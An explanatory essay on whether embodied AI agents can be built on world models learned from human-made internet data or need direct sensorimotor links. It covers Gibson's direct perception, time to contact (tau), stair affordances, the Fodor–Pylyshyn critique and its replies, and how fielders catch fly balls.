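# Embodiment and direct perception versus world models learned from human-centred internet data

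## What is the disagreement about?

Embodied AI studies machines, mainly robots, that sense and act through a body. Many of today's systems start from large models trained on text, photographs and video from the web, which people made almost entirely for other people. Researchers disagree about how well this prepares a machine to act. Some argue that skilled action depends on close links between what an agent senses and how it moves, and that web data contains very little information about those links. Others argue that only web data is broad enough to teach a machine how the physical world behaves, and that the machine can learn the missing links from a little practice with a body.

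A fielder could catch a fly ball by estimating its speed and direction, working out where it will land, and running to that spot. Or she could skip the calculation, keep her eyes on the ball, and run so that its image climbs at a steady rate. If the climb speeds up, the ball is going to pass over her head, so she backs up. If it slows down, the ball will drop in front of her, so she runs in. As long as she keeps the climb steady, she and the ball arrive at the same place, and she never needs to know where that is.

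The prediction method needs an internal model of how balls fly. This is a demanding requirement, but the fielder could also use the model to predict whether the ball will clear the fence. The steering method needs only one quantity that she can see and can change by running. It copes with a gust of wind because the gust immediately changes what she sees, but it can't predict whether the ball will clear the fence.

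### Loops and policies

An embodied agent is a system with sensors and a real or simulated body, whose actions change what it senses next. Examples include warehouse robots and walking figures in a physics simulator. Usage varies in borderline cases, and *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) also counts wearable assistants because it considers them embodied from the user's point of view.

Control is closed-loop when fresh sensing corrects each action, and open-loop when the agent acts for a while without that correction. The fielder who steers by the ball's image uses closed-loop control throughout. If she instead works out the landing spot and runs there with her head down, her control is open-loop. But an agent that predicts can still use feedback. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the usual method, model predictive control, in which the agent plans several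 steps ahead, carries out only the first, looks again and replans. Both sides can therefore use feedback, and they disagree about what is needed between sensing and acting.

A policy is the function that turns an agent's observations into actions. Zhu writes it as $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$, which means that at time $t$ the agent picks its action $a_t$ from a probability distribution $\pi$ that depends on its task $g$ and the history $h_t$ of its observations and actions so far. The steady-climb rule is a very small policy.

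Most of the large models in current robotics are built on language models. A vision-language model learns from images and text and answers in text, so it can name the cup in a photograph of a kitchen. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a vision-language model trained further to output robot actions. RT-2 and OpenVLA, for example, output an action as a string of discrete tokens, much as a language model outputs words. Developers build on language because text exists at a scale that no other kind of training data matches, as Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*.

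### Three things called a "world model"

The idea of a world model goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. The term now has at least three different meanings.

In the strictest sense, a world model is a predictor that takes actions into account. Pezzulo and colleagues define it as a set of latent states, which are states of the environment that the agent can't observe directly, plus a transition model of how those states change, partly through the agent's own actions. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, gives nearly the same definition in an interview with James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (2026). In his version, the model takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and returns the next state. The agent can then plan by choosing a target state and searching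 for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will lead there. The fielder who computes where the ball will land has a narrow world model in this sense.

"World model" can also mean a generator of video or three-dimensional scenes. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from World Labs, the company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, separates renderers, which output pixels for human eyes, from simulators, which output geometry and physics that a program can compute on. A renderer can produce a convincing drone shot of a city whose buildings lose their shape when you try to drive between them. Many video generators also don't take actions as input. They can continue a clip of a hand pushing something, but a user can't test what would have happened if the hand had pulled instead.

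In the loosest sense, a world model is whatever a language model has absorbed about the world from predicting text. Zhu points out that web text is full of events, actions and consequences, so a model that predicts it well may come to represent some of how the world works. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, calls such models implicit because the predictive structure stays inside the learned representations, with no separate dynamics model to run forward. It is unclear how widely these implicit models apply. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) introduces the term "local world model" for a representation that works only on some inputs, and speculates that a general-purpose system may have only local ones. Others doubt that language models have much of a world model. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues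 in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that they more likely rely on large collections of heuristics for predicting the next word.

Some authors use "world model" even more broadly. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) classes VLAs as "implicit world modeling", although it describes them as mapping sensory input to action without an explicit representation of the environment. By that definition, the fielder's steady-climb rule would nearly qualify too, and asking whether skilled action needs a world model would be meaningless. The question keeps its meaning under the strict definition, in which a world model makes predictions that depend on action.

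The disagreement involves two separate questions, whether an agent needs a model that predicts consequences and whether human data can supply what the agent needs. People who agree on one often disagree on the other. Followers of the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals directly perceive what they need for action, doubt that skilled action depends on internal prediction. Luis Favela describes ecological psychology, the school that Gibson began, as rejecting mental representation and inference outright. Pezzulo and colleagues accept predictive models but object to the data, and want agents to acquire their world models by acting. LeCun is also a strong critic of language models, but he faults them for having too little ability to predict consequences. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called producing actions without being able to foresee their outcome "a very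 bad way to produce an action". Jang (2026), in *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics*, wants a predictive model learned from video of people.

### The argument from embodiment

The following is a rough four-step reconstruction of the case against building embodied agents on web data. No single author presents it this way.

1. Skilled action runs largely on current information, taken relative to the agent's own body.
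2. Web data record what people describe and what people see. They leave out the agent's own actions, forces and body.
3. Models that learn from such data therefore represent the world in human terms and lack the direct links from sensing to acting.
4. Agents built on these models act by way of general descriptions, and pay for it in speed, robustness or dexterity.

The opening claim draws on ecological psychology and the wider tradition of embodied cognition, which *ENACT*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, summarises as the view that intelligence comes from sensorimotor interaction rather than passive observation. The phrase "relative to the agent's own body" is less intuitive. Jang, who disagrees with the overall argument, has a good example of how the ways to pick up an object depend on the hand. When a credit card lies flat on a table, a dexterous hand can slide a fingertip under its edge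 and pinch it. A gripper with two parallel jaws can't do that, so it pushes the card to the edge of the table and clamps it from the side.

Hardly anyone disputes the limits of web data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that web data supply semantic knowledge but no control values for a particular body, such as how hard to grip. Video of people at work comes closer, but according to *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026), it still lacks action labels that a robot could execute and proprioceptive context, the body's sense of its own position and movement. Robot trajectories and logs from fleets of machines contain both. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026) calls this action-labelled data the scarcest input in the field and says that nobody can scrape it from the web.

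Conclusions about the models are much less secure than claims about the data. Spiegel argues that training at scale teaches models to copy the concepts people already have, when they should learn to form new ones from experience. Pezzulo and colleagues write that in human development, language builds on world models the child already has from interacting with things and people, whereas current systems begin with language and attach the other senses to it. They also call the training passive, because somebody else picks the data and the learner gathers none of it. These are fair descriptions of how developers train the models, but they are objections only if learning in the reverse order gives worse results, and that takes a further argument. Data can also contain information that nobody has labelled. A film of fingers sinking into a sponge has no force readings, but a model can learn something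 from it about how hard the fingers press.

An instruction from Pezzulo and colleagues illustrates the disadvantage for agents: "pass me the cup, but be careful, it is fragile." A model with web knowledge can find the cup and connect "fragile" with "gently", but the fingers also have to change their pressure the moment the cup begins to slip. If each such correction has to pass through a general account of the scene, it will come late. The argument is weak here because the correction may not have to. A VLA maps camera images to motor commands, and nothing in that form requires a description in between. The final step of the argument therefore assumes that further training on robot data doesn't build the direct links that web data left out.

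### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Writers on this subject sometimes call these direct links shortcuts, which invites confusion, because in machine learning the word usually names a fault.

A sensorimotor shortcut links something sensed directly to a successful action, without a general description of the scene in between, as with the fielder's steady climb. Shortcut learning happens when a model gets the right answers in training by relying on a cue that merely happens to accompany them. Spiegel's essay gives an example from OthelloGPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. One rule it learned is roughly that if B4 has not appeared in the list of moves before A4, then square B4 is empty, which is often but not always true. Spiegel thinks this tendency is general, because training on next-word prediction keeps whatever helps to predict the next word. If something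 easier than a world model is enough, the model will probably learn that instead.

The two cues work for different reasons. A steadily climbing image goes with a catchable ball because of geometry, in any ballpark. The rule about B4 holds, to the extent it does, because of how games tend to go. So a critic can complain, without contradiction, that web-trained models have too many shortcuts of one kind, accidental cues from the data, and too few of another, lawful links between what a body senses and what it does.

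### The case for human data

On the opposing side, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (no relation to the American company Physical Intelligence) argues in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well any system can generalize. Better architectures and more computing power only help a system approach that limit faster. The team holds that only the open internet, with its hundreds of billions of images, videos and texts, is diverse enough. Even without labels, ordinary video shows that objects persist when out of view, how rigid things differ from soft ones, and the limits on how things move. The team would therefore train in a funnel, with web data as the largest part, a smaller filtered and partly synthetic set in the middle, and a small amount of real robot data at the end.

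Jang, an Nvidia researcher writing in a personal capacity, makes the same case from the side of robotics. Robot data is usually collected by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task. This requires hardware, space and skilled operators, and the number of robots limits how fast data can be collected. Jang compares humans to robots already deployed at scale, with eight billion of them awake about 16 hours a day. Jang imagines recording 100 million hours of human activity, roughly 150 lifetimes, from cameras on people's heads and wrists. A model would learn from the footage how the world responds to handling, and a few hours of "play", in which the robot moves about and handles things, would calibrate the model to the robot's body. Zhu makes the milder claim that pretraining provides broad knowledge, which interaction grounds and refines.

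Jang also argues that the direct mapping from observation to action is itself the dead end, because it ties whatever the model learns to one body and one camera position, offers no way to check what the model has understood, and can't use the huge stock of video without action labels. On this view, the close fit between senses and body that the embodied camp values keeps the model's knowledge from transferring to other bodies.

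A formula in Zhu's paper helps to locate the quarrel. Write $o_{t+1}$ for what the agent will observe next. The joint probability of that observation and the action leading to it splits into two factors:

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g)\; p(a_t \mid h_t, o_{t+1}, g)$$

The factor $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g)$ forecasts how the scene will look next as the task proceeds. A model can learn something close to it from video, because the training data doesn't have to include the motor commands that produced the change. The factor $p(a_t \mid h_t, o_{t+1}, g)$ is the inverse dynamics, which predicts the action of this particular body that will produce a given change in the scene. Learning it requires records of actions. In the simplest arrangement, which Vincent Sitzmann describes in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, a model generates a video of somebody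 picking up a mug, and the robot follows the path of the hand in the video.

People who favour human data are betting that forecasting is the hard part and inverse dynamics a modest addition. The embodied camp thinks most of what we call skill is in the inverse dynamics. Zhu gives two reasons to worry about the bet: a forecast may show something the body can't do, and different actions may produce much the same visible change. For example, two grips on an egg can look alike on film when only one is safe. Jang accepts much of this. Inverse dynamics gets harder to learn as hands gain dozens of actuators, nobody yet knows how much play learning it will take, and video doesn't record force or touch. Jang hypothesises that models trained mainly on video will need only small amounts of force and touch data, but says this remains to be demonstrated.

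## What is direct perception, and can perception be direct?

If skilled action relies largely on current information, the senses must receive information good enough to act on. Psychologists have mostly doubted that they do. The image in the eye is flat, and a small object nearby can cast the same image as a large one far away. On the standard account, which Hermann von Helmholtz gave its classic form in the nineteenth century, the brain makes up for the missing information by unconscious inference, combining the image with memory and assumptions to conclude what is probably out there. An engineer who accepts this account will want a robot to build a model of the scene before it moves.

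James Gibson (1904–1979), who taught at Cornell University, thought it was a mistake to explain perception by starting from a single image. Animals move, and the light that reaches a moving eye has much more structure than any snapshot. Direct perception is his claim that an animal perceives its surroundings by picking up this structure, without having to infer anything.

### Light around a moving observer

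*The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* (1966) separates two meanings of "to sense": having a sensation and detecting something. Gibson held that perception requires only detection. For example, some blind people detect a wall ahead of them by hearing echoes but feel it as a kind of touch on the face, without knowing which sense they are using.

To work out what an eye can detect, Gibson first described the light in a room. Light from a lamp scatters off the walls, table and floor on to other surfaces, until rays from every direction cross at every point in the air. At any such point, the light from the tabletop differs in intensity and colour from the light from the wall behind it, so there is a border between them. Gibson called the whole surrounding pattern the ambient optic array. It is made up of angles nested inside larger angles. The table takes up one angle at the eye, the tabletop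 a smaller one within it, and the grain of the wood many smaller ones still.

Gibson cared about the borders because they are relations, which can stay the same when the amount of light changes. In an unpublished manuscript of January 1969, *"Information" in Visual Theory*, he distinguished the information in light from the impulses in the optic nerve. Information in light is outside the observer and available to anyone who stands in the same place, and he wrote that "it does not have to be interpreted".

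When the observer moves, part of the array changes and part stays the same. *The Ambient Optic Array (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 5)* (2026), a commentary by the psychologist Andrew Wilson on Gibson's last book, explains the two parts. Perspective structure differs from one viewpoint to the next, and the way it changes corresponds to the observer's path. Invariant structure persists because the surfaces persist. As you walk past a table, the outline of its top goes through a series of lopsided shapes, but certain relations among its four corners stay the same, and those relations belong to a rectangle. You therefore get information about the table and your own movement at the same time.

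Psychologists have built distorted rooms that show how much the movement matters. The walls and floor are slanting trapezoids that project the same borders as an ordinary room from one viewpoint, so someone who looks from there with one eye and a motionless head sees an ordinary room. On the standard theory, this is evidence that we construct what we see by educated guessing. Gibson pointed out that the illusion collapses as soon as the person moves or opens the other eye. Many rooms could produce either the seated view or the standing view, but he argued that only one layout could produce the flow between them as the person stands up.

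Optic flow determines a room's shape, provided nothing in it is moving, but not its size. A room twice as large would produce exactly the same flow for an observer who rose twice as far. Something else has to set the scale, and the obvious candidate is the observer's own body.

Optic flow also shows where an observer is going. As she moves over open ground, every point in the scene shifts except the horizon, the point she is heading for and the point directly behind her. The rest streams outward from the point ahead. Gibson and two colleagues derived a formula for this flow in a 1955 paper on landing aircraft. A pilot can steer by keeping the centre of the outward flow on the runway.

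Flow even carries information about things that are out of sight. When a chair comes between you and a patterned wall, the pattern gradually disappears at the chair's leading edge and reappears at its trailing edge. Demolishing the wall or turning off the light would not produce this orderly loss and return. According to *The Ambient Optic Array (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 5)*, this is how we see that the wall is hidden but still exists.

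For Gibson, the organ of sight includes the head that turns and the body that walks, as well as the eyes. A person who can't make something out leans over or goes closer. On this account, perception is closed-loop, like the fielder's run.

### Time to contact

The best-known test of these ideas concerns a single optical quantity. Suppose an object of width $s$ is at distance $z$ and approaches at a constant speed $v$. As long as it looks fairly small, it takes up an angle of about $\theta = s/z$ at the eye. The angle grows as the distance shrinks, at the rate $\dot\theta = sv/z^2$. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

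$$\frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} = \frac{s/z}{sv/z^2} = \frac{z}{v}$$

The width cancels out, leaving the distance divided by the speed, which is the time left before contact. The psychologist David Lee named this ratio tau. If an object takes up 0.02 radians, a little over one degree, and the angle is growing by 0.01 radians per second, it will arrive in 2 seconds. It could be a ball 20 centimetres across, 10 metres away and coming at 5 metres per second, or a road sign 60 centimetres across, 30 metres away, as seen by a driver doing 15 metres per second. The eye can't tell these apart from the angle and its growth alone, but it doesn't need to in order to time a response.

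In 1976 Lee, in *A Theory of Visual Control of Braking Based on Information about Time-to-Collision*, argued that drivers could brake with this information alone. At constant speed, tau falls by one second every second. Braking slows the countdown. If the driver decelerates at a rate $d$, the rate of change of tau is

$$\dot\tau = -1 + \frac{zd}{v^2}$$

A car braking at $d$ needs a distance of $v^2/2d$ to stop. It therefore stops in time if $zd/v^2$ is at least one half, which means that $\dot\tau$ is no lower than −0.5. So the driver only has to notice how fast the countdown is running, and press harder if it is running down by more than half a second per second. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from an obstacle, the numbers work out like this:

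| Deceleration (m/s²) | Rate of change of tau | Distance needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.625 | 67 m | Hits the obstacle |
| 4 | −0.5 | 50 m | Stops just at it |
| 5 | −0.375 | 40 m | Stops short |

A driver could also brake so as to hold the countdown rate steady. If that rate is below one half, the car comes to rest at the obstacle while the driver gradually eases off the brake. If it is between one half and one, the car is still moving when it reaches the obstacle, and the driver has to brake harder and harder on the way. Lee's test drivers kept to a rate of about 0.425, which would bring them to a stop.

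Birds appear to prefer the harder arrival when landing on a perch. Lee, Davies and colleagues (1993), in *Visual Control of Velocity of Approach by Pigeons When Landing*, analysed film of 46 flights along a cage to a perch 2 centimetres thick. In some flights the pigeon had one eye covered, and in others it had tape near an eye as a control. The countdown rate averaged 0.78 in normal flights, 0.81 with the tape and 0.79 with one eye covered, so the birds were still moving slowly when they reached the perch, and they landed about as well without binocular vision. Plots of tau against time were very close to straight lines, as expected if the countdown rate is constant, and plots of speed against time were less straight. But this comparison favours tau too much. Time to contact has to reach zero on any flight that ends in a landing, so a plot of it will look fairly straight whatever the bird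 does.

The evidence from people is mixed. In *Visual Control of Braking*, Yilmaz and Warren (1995) had participants use a brake to control a simulated approach to an object. Some displays showed a checkerboard ground, which gives information about speed and distance, and others showed only the expanding object. The average rate of change of tau was −0.51, almost exactly Lee's value, and removing the ground made no overall difference. But *A Test of the Tau-Dot Hypothesis of Braking Control* (2006) found little support for Lee's rule when drivers of real, instrumented vehicles tried to stop as close as possible to a target from various speeds and distances. The paper compared the rule with the idea that drivers estimate the ideal deceleration, the steady braking that would stop them exactly at the target. The ideal deceleration is $v^2/2z$, or equivalently $v/2\tau$, so a driver who used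 it would need to see speed as well as tau.

Tau itself also has problems. The ratio gives the right time only if the approach speed is constant. Suppose somebody drops a ball from 5 metres above your hand. After 0.3 seconds tau is about 1.55 seconds, but the ball will arrive in 0.71. After 0.8 seconds tau is 0.24 and the true time is 0.21. If you relied on tau, you would be very late if you committed early and slightly late if you waited. Smeets, Brenner and colleagues (1996) report that people's timing when they hit a moving target depends strongly on how fast they perceive it to be moving, but a pure tau rule does not use speed separately.

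Brouwer, Brenner and Smeets (2003) list many studies that use tau to explain behaviour, including gannets folding their wings before they hit the water and people catching and punching balls, alongside several that propose alternatives. James Tresilian's review, *Visually timed action* (1999), concluded that the tau hypothesis is false. In his view, people draw on many sources of information about time to collision, including tau, and the mix depends on the task. This seriously weakens the idea that one optical variable explains all timing. It is less of a problem for the broader idea that people act on visual quantities without first reconstructing the scene, because a driver could combine two or three such quantities and still have no model of the road.

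### Affordances and the stairs

Time to contact is the same for any observer in the same place moving at the same speed, but much of what an animal needs to know depends on its body. Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill. He used it in his 1966 book and explained it at length in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). A surface that is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough affords standing on. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but as an affordance they have to be measured relative to a particular animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a cow. A five-inch cube fits in a human hand, but a ten-inch one doesn't. A surface at knee height affords sitting, so the right height is lower for a child than for an adult.

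Affordances exist whether or not anyone notices them, and one object can have many. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or part of a wall, and Gibson insisted that a person can see these uses without first classifying it as a stone. He also claimed that infants notice what objects afford before they notice colour or shape. It is harder to explain how light could carry such information. Gibson proposed that if the layout and composition of surfaces *constitute* what they afford, then to see the layout is to see the affordance. *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), Wilson's commentary on the chapter, acknowledges that researchers still argue about what affordances are and how they work.

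William Warren tested the idea in the laboratory in 1984, in three experiments that varied the riser height of stairs (the height of each step) in relation to the climber's leg length. He wanted to know whether people's judgements of which stairs they could climb followed from the mechanics of their bodies, and whether they preferred to look at the stairs that took the least energy to climb. Short and tall people gave different limits in centimetres, but when he divided riser height by leg length, the limit was 0.88 for both groups, as Snapp-Childs and Bingham (2009) report. That is about 70 centimetres for a person with 80-centimetre legs and about 84 for one with 95-centimetre legs. A biomechanical model of climbing predicted this limit, and measurements of energy use predicted which risers people preferred.

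The 0.88 figure shouldn't be treated as universal. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that researchers define such critical points in very different ways, which makes studies hard to compare. Leg length also doesn't account for strength and flexibility, which matter a good deal to older climbers. Still, the main result is hard to explain if people see stair height in centimetres and compare it with a separately known limit, because they would have to do this very accurately without noticing.

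Geometry suggests how the light could supply the ratio of riser height to leg length directly. On level ground, the horizon is at the observer's eye height. For eye height $h$ and a riser of height $r$ at distance $z$, the foot of the riser lies below the horizon by an angle whose tangent is $h/z$, and the top by an angle whose tangent is $(h-r)/z$. The difference between these tangents, divided by the first, is $r/h$. The distance cancels out, as size did in the case of tau. For a person with eyes 1.6 metres from the ground, a 70-centimetre riser reaches 44 per cent of the way up to the horizon, whether it is 4 metres away or 10. Legs are about half of eye height in people of ordinary build, so 44 per cent of eye height is about 88 per cent of leg length. This doesn't prove that people use the ratio, but it shows that at least one affordance can be available in the light, scaled to the observer's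 body.

### Is "pickup" an explanation?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made the most influential attack on Gibson in *How direct is visual perception?* (1981), arguing that his theory is either empty or a version of the one he rejected.

Gibson explains perception as the pickup of invariants. Unless he limits which properties can count as invariants and which processes can count as pickup, his theory allows explanations that nobody would accept. One is that people see that something is a shoe by picking up the property of being a shoe, which all shoes and only shoes share. Another is that the art critic Bernard Berenson, who could tell a genuine Leonardo da Vinci by looking, did so by picking up the property of having been painted by Leonardo. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't suppose that Gibson would accept either explanation.

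They then look for a limit in Gibson's writings and find none that works. Gibson says that animals perceive "ecological" properties such as texture, slant and edibility, rather than the properties in physics textbooks. But he never says what makes a property ecological, except that animals like us can perceive it, so the definition is circular. He might reply that perceivers pick up whatever their perceptual systems respond to, but this fails in a similar way, because he lets those systems grow more subtle with practice and states no limit, so Berenson's could come to respond to Leonardos.

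The most promising way for Gibson to limit what can be perceived directly is to say that a perceiver picks up only properties that have lawful effects on light. Laws support predictions about new cases, as "All mammals have hearts" does. "All mammals were born before 1982" was true when Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote their paper, but it gave no reason to expect that births would stop. They think there is much to be said for limiting pickup to lawful properties, but that this excludes the affordances Gibson cared most about. Texture and slant structure light in lawful ways, but edible things as a class don't, because they come in every shape and colour. The same is true of things one can write with. If we nevertheless see that something is edible, we must infer this from its shape, colour and texture, as the standard account says.

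They also argue that perceiving even slant and shape requires inference. When two things occur together, separating them can show which one the observer depends on. People see an object when a hologram produces the light without the object, but they see nothing when the lamp is off and the object is still there. The visual system therefore responds to light, and any knowledge of objects has to be inferred from it. People also usually see only a sample of the light that would determine what is there, so they must infer the rest.

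Finally, a theory of direct perception has to explain error. People eat poisonous mushrooms that look edible. On the standard account, they made a mistaken inference. If perceiving that something is edible means picking up its edibility, then a person who gets it wrong can't have been picking up edibility, and Gibson needs a separate account of what that person was doing. Gibsonians often reply that the person failed to pick up enough information. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that a bird can fly into a window in light that would be enough for a person to see the glass, and the obvious difference is that the person knows more about windows.

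Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that their own view has the same problem. Every inference needs premises, and the first premises can't be inferred, so any theory needs some direct detection. But "detector" can be applied as loosely as "pickup", since a whole person could count as a device that converts light into the word "shoe". They think the problem can be solved, but only by giving up Gibson's requirement that perception never involve inference.

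### The ecological replies

Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace published a long reply in the same year. They mainly argued that the two sides were talking about different things. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain how people come to *believe* that something is a shoe or a Leonardo, while Gibson wanted to explain how animals adjust what they are doing. Someone writing at a desk is thinking about words, but her trunk, head, arm and fingers have to keep adjusting to the desk, the pen and the paper. Most of that perceiving has no name and never becomes a judgement. Turvey and his colleagues accepted that people make inferences, but proposed to keep the word "perception" for relations between an animal and its surroundings that follow laws of nature, and to treat beliefs about shoes and paintings separately.

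This answers the charge of emptiness. "Pickup" now excludes Berenson's feat, because no law connects Leonardo's authorship to the structure of light. Researchers must also establish directness case by case, by finding a law that connects a property to the light and then showing that animals use it. Tau and the riser ratio pass at least the first part of this test, but edibility very probably fails it in general. If so, the theory loses much of what Gibson promised, since he meant it to cover the meaning of things quite broadly.

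Turvey and his colleagues then criticized the inferential account in turn. An animal that infers "I can climb this" from patterns of light must already have the idea of something climbable. If it got that idea by inference, it needed earlier ideas, which raise the same problem. They gave the example of the marsh periwinkle, a snail that lives among plant stems on tidal flats. When the tide is out, the stems are obstacles to it. Just before the water arrives, it heads for the nearest stem and climbs it. Limpets in South Africa flee from or attack certain predators, depending on their size relative to the predator. Turvey and his colleagues found it absurd to credit these animals with concepts and hypotheses.

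It is absurd, but the regress isn't as vicious as they claimed. Natural selection can build a snail that heads for upright shapes when the water comes in, without any snail having to form a hypothesis about stems. A critic could say that evolution has built the inference into the snail's nervous system, while a follower of Gibson could say that the snail responds directly to a climbable thing. It is unclear what observation would distinguish the two views.

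The reply to the problem of incomplete samples was that a real animal can always look again. That is usually true, and Fodor and Pylyshyn did underrate it, but a driver who glimpses a child's foot behind a parked van has to brake before she can look again. Favela argues that the supposed problem of illusion disappears once we consider creatures actively engaged with their surroundings. The distorted room supports him, since it fools only people who keep still, but the bird that hit the window was moving freely.

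Wilson has since defended the theory against a different kind of objection, based on evolutionary simulations by Donald Hoffman and colleagues. Creatures in the simulations competed for a resource, such as water, that was best in moderate amounts. Each creature could perceive only a few distinct states. Some used them to sort the resource by quantity, and others by how much good it would do them. The second group drove the first to extinction. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that evolution favours useful fictions over accurate perception, so it would never have produced the accurate perceivers that Gibson described. Wilson (2021), in *Interface Theory vs Gibson*, replies that this misdescribes Gibson's perceivers, who see affordances rather than quantities. An affordance is a fact about what a thing will do for a particular animal, so in these simulations, seeing affordances accurately would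 be the same as seeing the payoff.

That seems right as an answer to the simulations, but it assumes that affordances structure light in ways an animal can detect. Wilson acknowledges this, saying that the analysis predicts direct perception to the extent that these properties create information about themselves. There is a good case that they do for stairs, but not for whether a mushroom will make you ill.

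### Strong and weak readings

The claim that perception is direct has a strong and a weak reading, and the objections affect them very differently. On the strong reading, perception involves no internal processing or representation. On the weak reading, an animal may do plenty of processing, but it can work out the quantity its task requires and act on that without needing to build a general reconstruction of the scene first.

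Gibson leaned towards the strong reading. Mace, one of the four who replied in 1981, summarises the major claims as being that images or representations don't mediate perception, and that perception doesn't depend on any form of memory or schemata. This is hard to sustain even for tau. The visual system has to register both how large an image is and how fast it is growing. Detecting growth means comparing moments, so the nervous system has to retain something of the earlier moment, if only for a fraction of a second. Gibson sometimes said that perceptual systems "resonate" to information, which Fodor and Pylyshyn fairly called a metaphor without a mechanism.

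The strong reading has one decent defence, which is that a device can respond to a complicated quantity without calculating it from simpler ones. A planimeter, an old drafting instrument, gives the area of a shape when you trace the outline, and it never measures a length or a width. Perhaps eyes and brains respond to tau in the same way, without representing size or speed at any stage. That would be a good reason not to call the process inference, but it would still happen inside the animal, and some state of the brain would still vary with time to contact. Many people would call that state a representation.

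These objections leave the weak reading intact. Fodor and Pylyshyn show that getting from light to *beliefs about objects* takes more than light, but not that a driver must work out the positions of the cars, the kerb and the trees before she brakes. If tau, or tau with speed, controls the pressure on the pedal, she may brake without forming any belief about an object. Fodor and Pylyshyn also offered a conciliatory reading of Gibson, on which much of what he said about the information in light is true and important and fits within ordinary cognitive psychology. Tresilian (1991) went further in his doctoral thesis, *Perceptual Control of Interceptive Timing*, and argued that modern versions of the ecological and computational approaches are largely complementary and often equivalent. He wrote this before his attack on tau, and the two views are consistent.

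The argument about robots needs only the weak reading. Any robot with a computer in it processes information, so a theory that forbade processing would be no use to the people who build them. Even Rodney Brooks's robots of the 1980s, which connected sensors to motors without a central model of the scene, relied on computation. The embodied camp has to show that many skilled tasks have a short route from sensing to acting, and that a robot does worse at them if it goes through a general description first.

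The weak reading can't show from first principles that internal models are impossible or useless, and it doesn't cover tasks where the current light lacks the information. Wilson mentions one that critics have raised, imagining catching a fly ball. Because the weak reading allows internal processing, it also can't rule out that a network trained on web data has acquired short routes of its own. Whether it has depends on the particular network and task.

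The two worked examples also suggest that some short routes will be easier than others to learn from other people's recordings. Tau is the same for any eye or camera in the same place and moving at the same speed, so film shot from a moving car contains it. The riser ratio depends on leg length, but footage from a head-worn camera shows a step's height relative to the camera's. For the wearer, this is nearly as good as seeing it in leg lengths, because head height is roughly proportional to leg length. But a robot with short legs and a camera on a tall mast would see a step at the same 44 per cent of camera height and be unable to climb it.

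## Do people steer by what they see or by an internal model?

People may not use the information in light even when it is enough to guide their actions. A driver who could brake by tau might instead picture where her car will stop. To find out which method people use, psychologists have most intensively studied the outfielder problem, or how a fielder catches a fly ball. The geometry is simple enough to work out exactly, and the two methods seem very different.

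Researchers call the steering method on-line control, because what the fielder sees at each moment governs how she runs. On the rival account, model-based control, what she sees feeds an internal model of the ball's flight, and the model governs how she runs. *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target*, Zhao's 2015 doctoral thesis, adds that something counts as an internal model only if it can keep working for a while after the input stops. The obvious test is therefore to hide the ball and watch what the fielder does.

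### Why a steady climb means a catch

The physicist Seville Chapman worked out the steering method in 1968. Suppose the ball leaves the bat at the height of the fielder's eyes, travels horizontally at speed $v$, meets no air resistance and comes back down to eye height after $T$ seconds. If $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, the ball's height above eye level at time $t$ is

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g\, t\,(T-t)$$

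A fielder who is already standing at the landing point is a horizontal distance $x = v(T-t)$ from the ball. The tangent of the angle $\alpha$ at which she looks up is the height divided by that distance:

$$\tan\alpha = \frac{y}{x} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\, g\, t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)} = \frac{gt}{2v}$$

The flight time cancels out, leaving a quantity that rises in proportion to time. It keeps rising at the same rate after the ball passes its peak, because the ball is getting closer as it falls.

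Take a ball with a horizontal speed of 12 metres per second that stays up for 3.5 seconds. It climbs to about 15 metres and lands 42 metres away. The tangent for three fielders who stand still is:

| Where the fielder stands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.23 |
| 5 m too far forward | 0.49 | 1.13 | 7.36 |
| 5 m too far back | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

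*Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* describes the problem using an imaginary screen in front of the fielder. If the screen is one metre from her eye, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle is the height of its image above eye level, in metres. For a fielder at the landing point, the image rises 41 centimetres every second. If she is too far forward, it rises rapidly off the top of the screen, and if she is too far back, it slows almost to a stop.

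Chapman's rule, now known as optical acceleration cancellation, is to run so that the ball's image neither speeds up nor slows down. The table covers only fielders who stand still, but the rule also works for a fielder who runs. If she keeps the tangent of the ball's elevation angle equal to $ct$, where $c$ is any constant rate, then her horizontal distance from the ball is $x = y/(ct)$, where $y$ is the ball's height. When $y$ falls to zero, $x$ does too.

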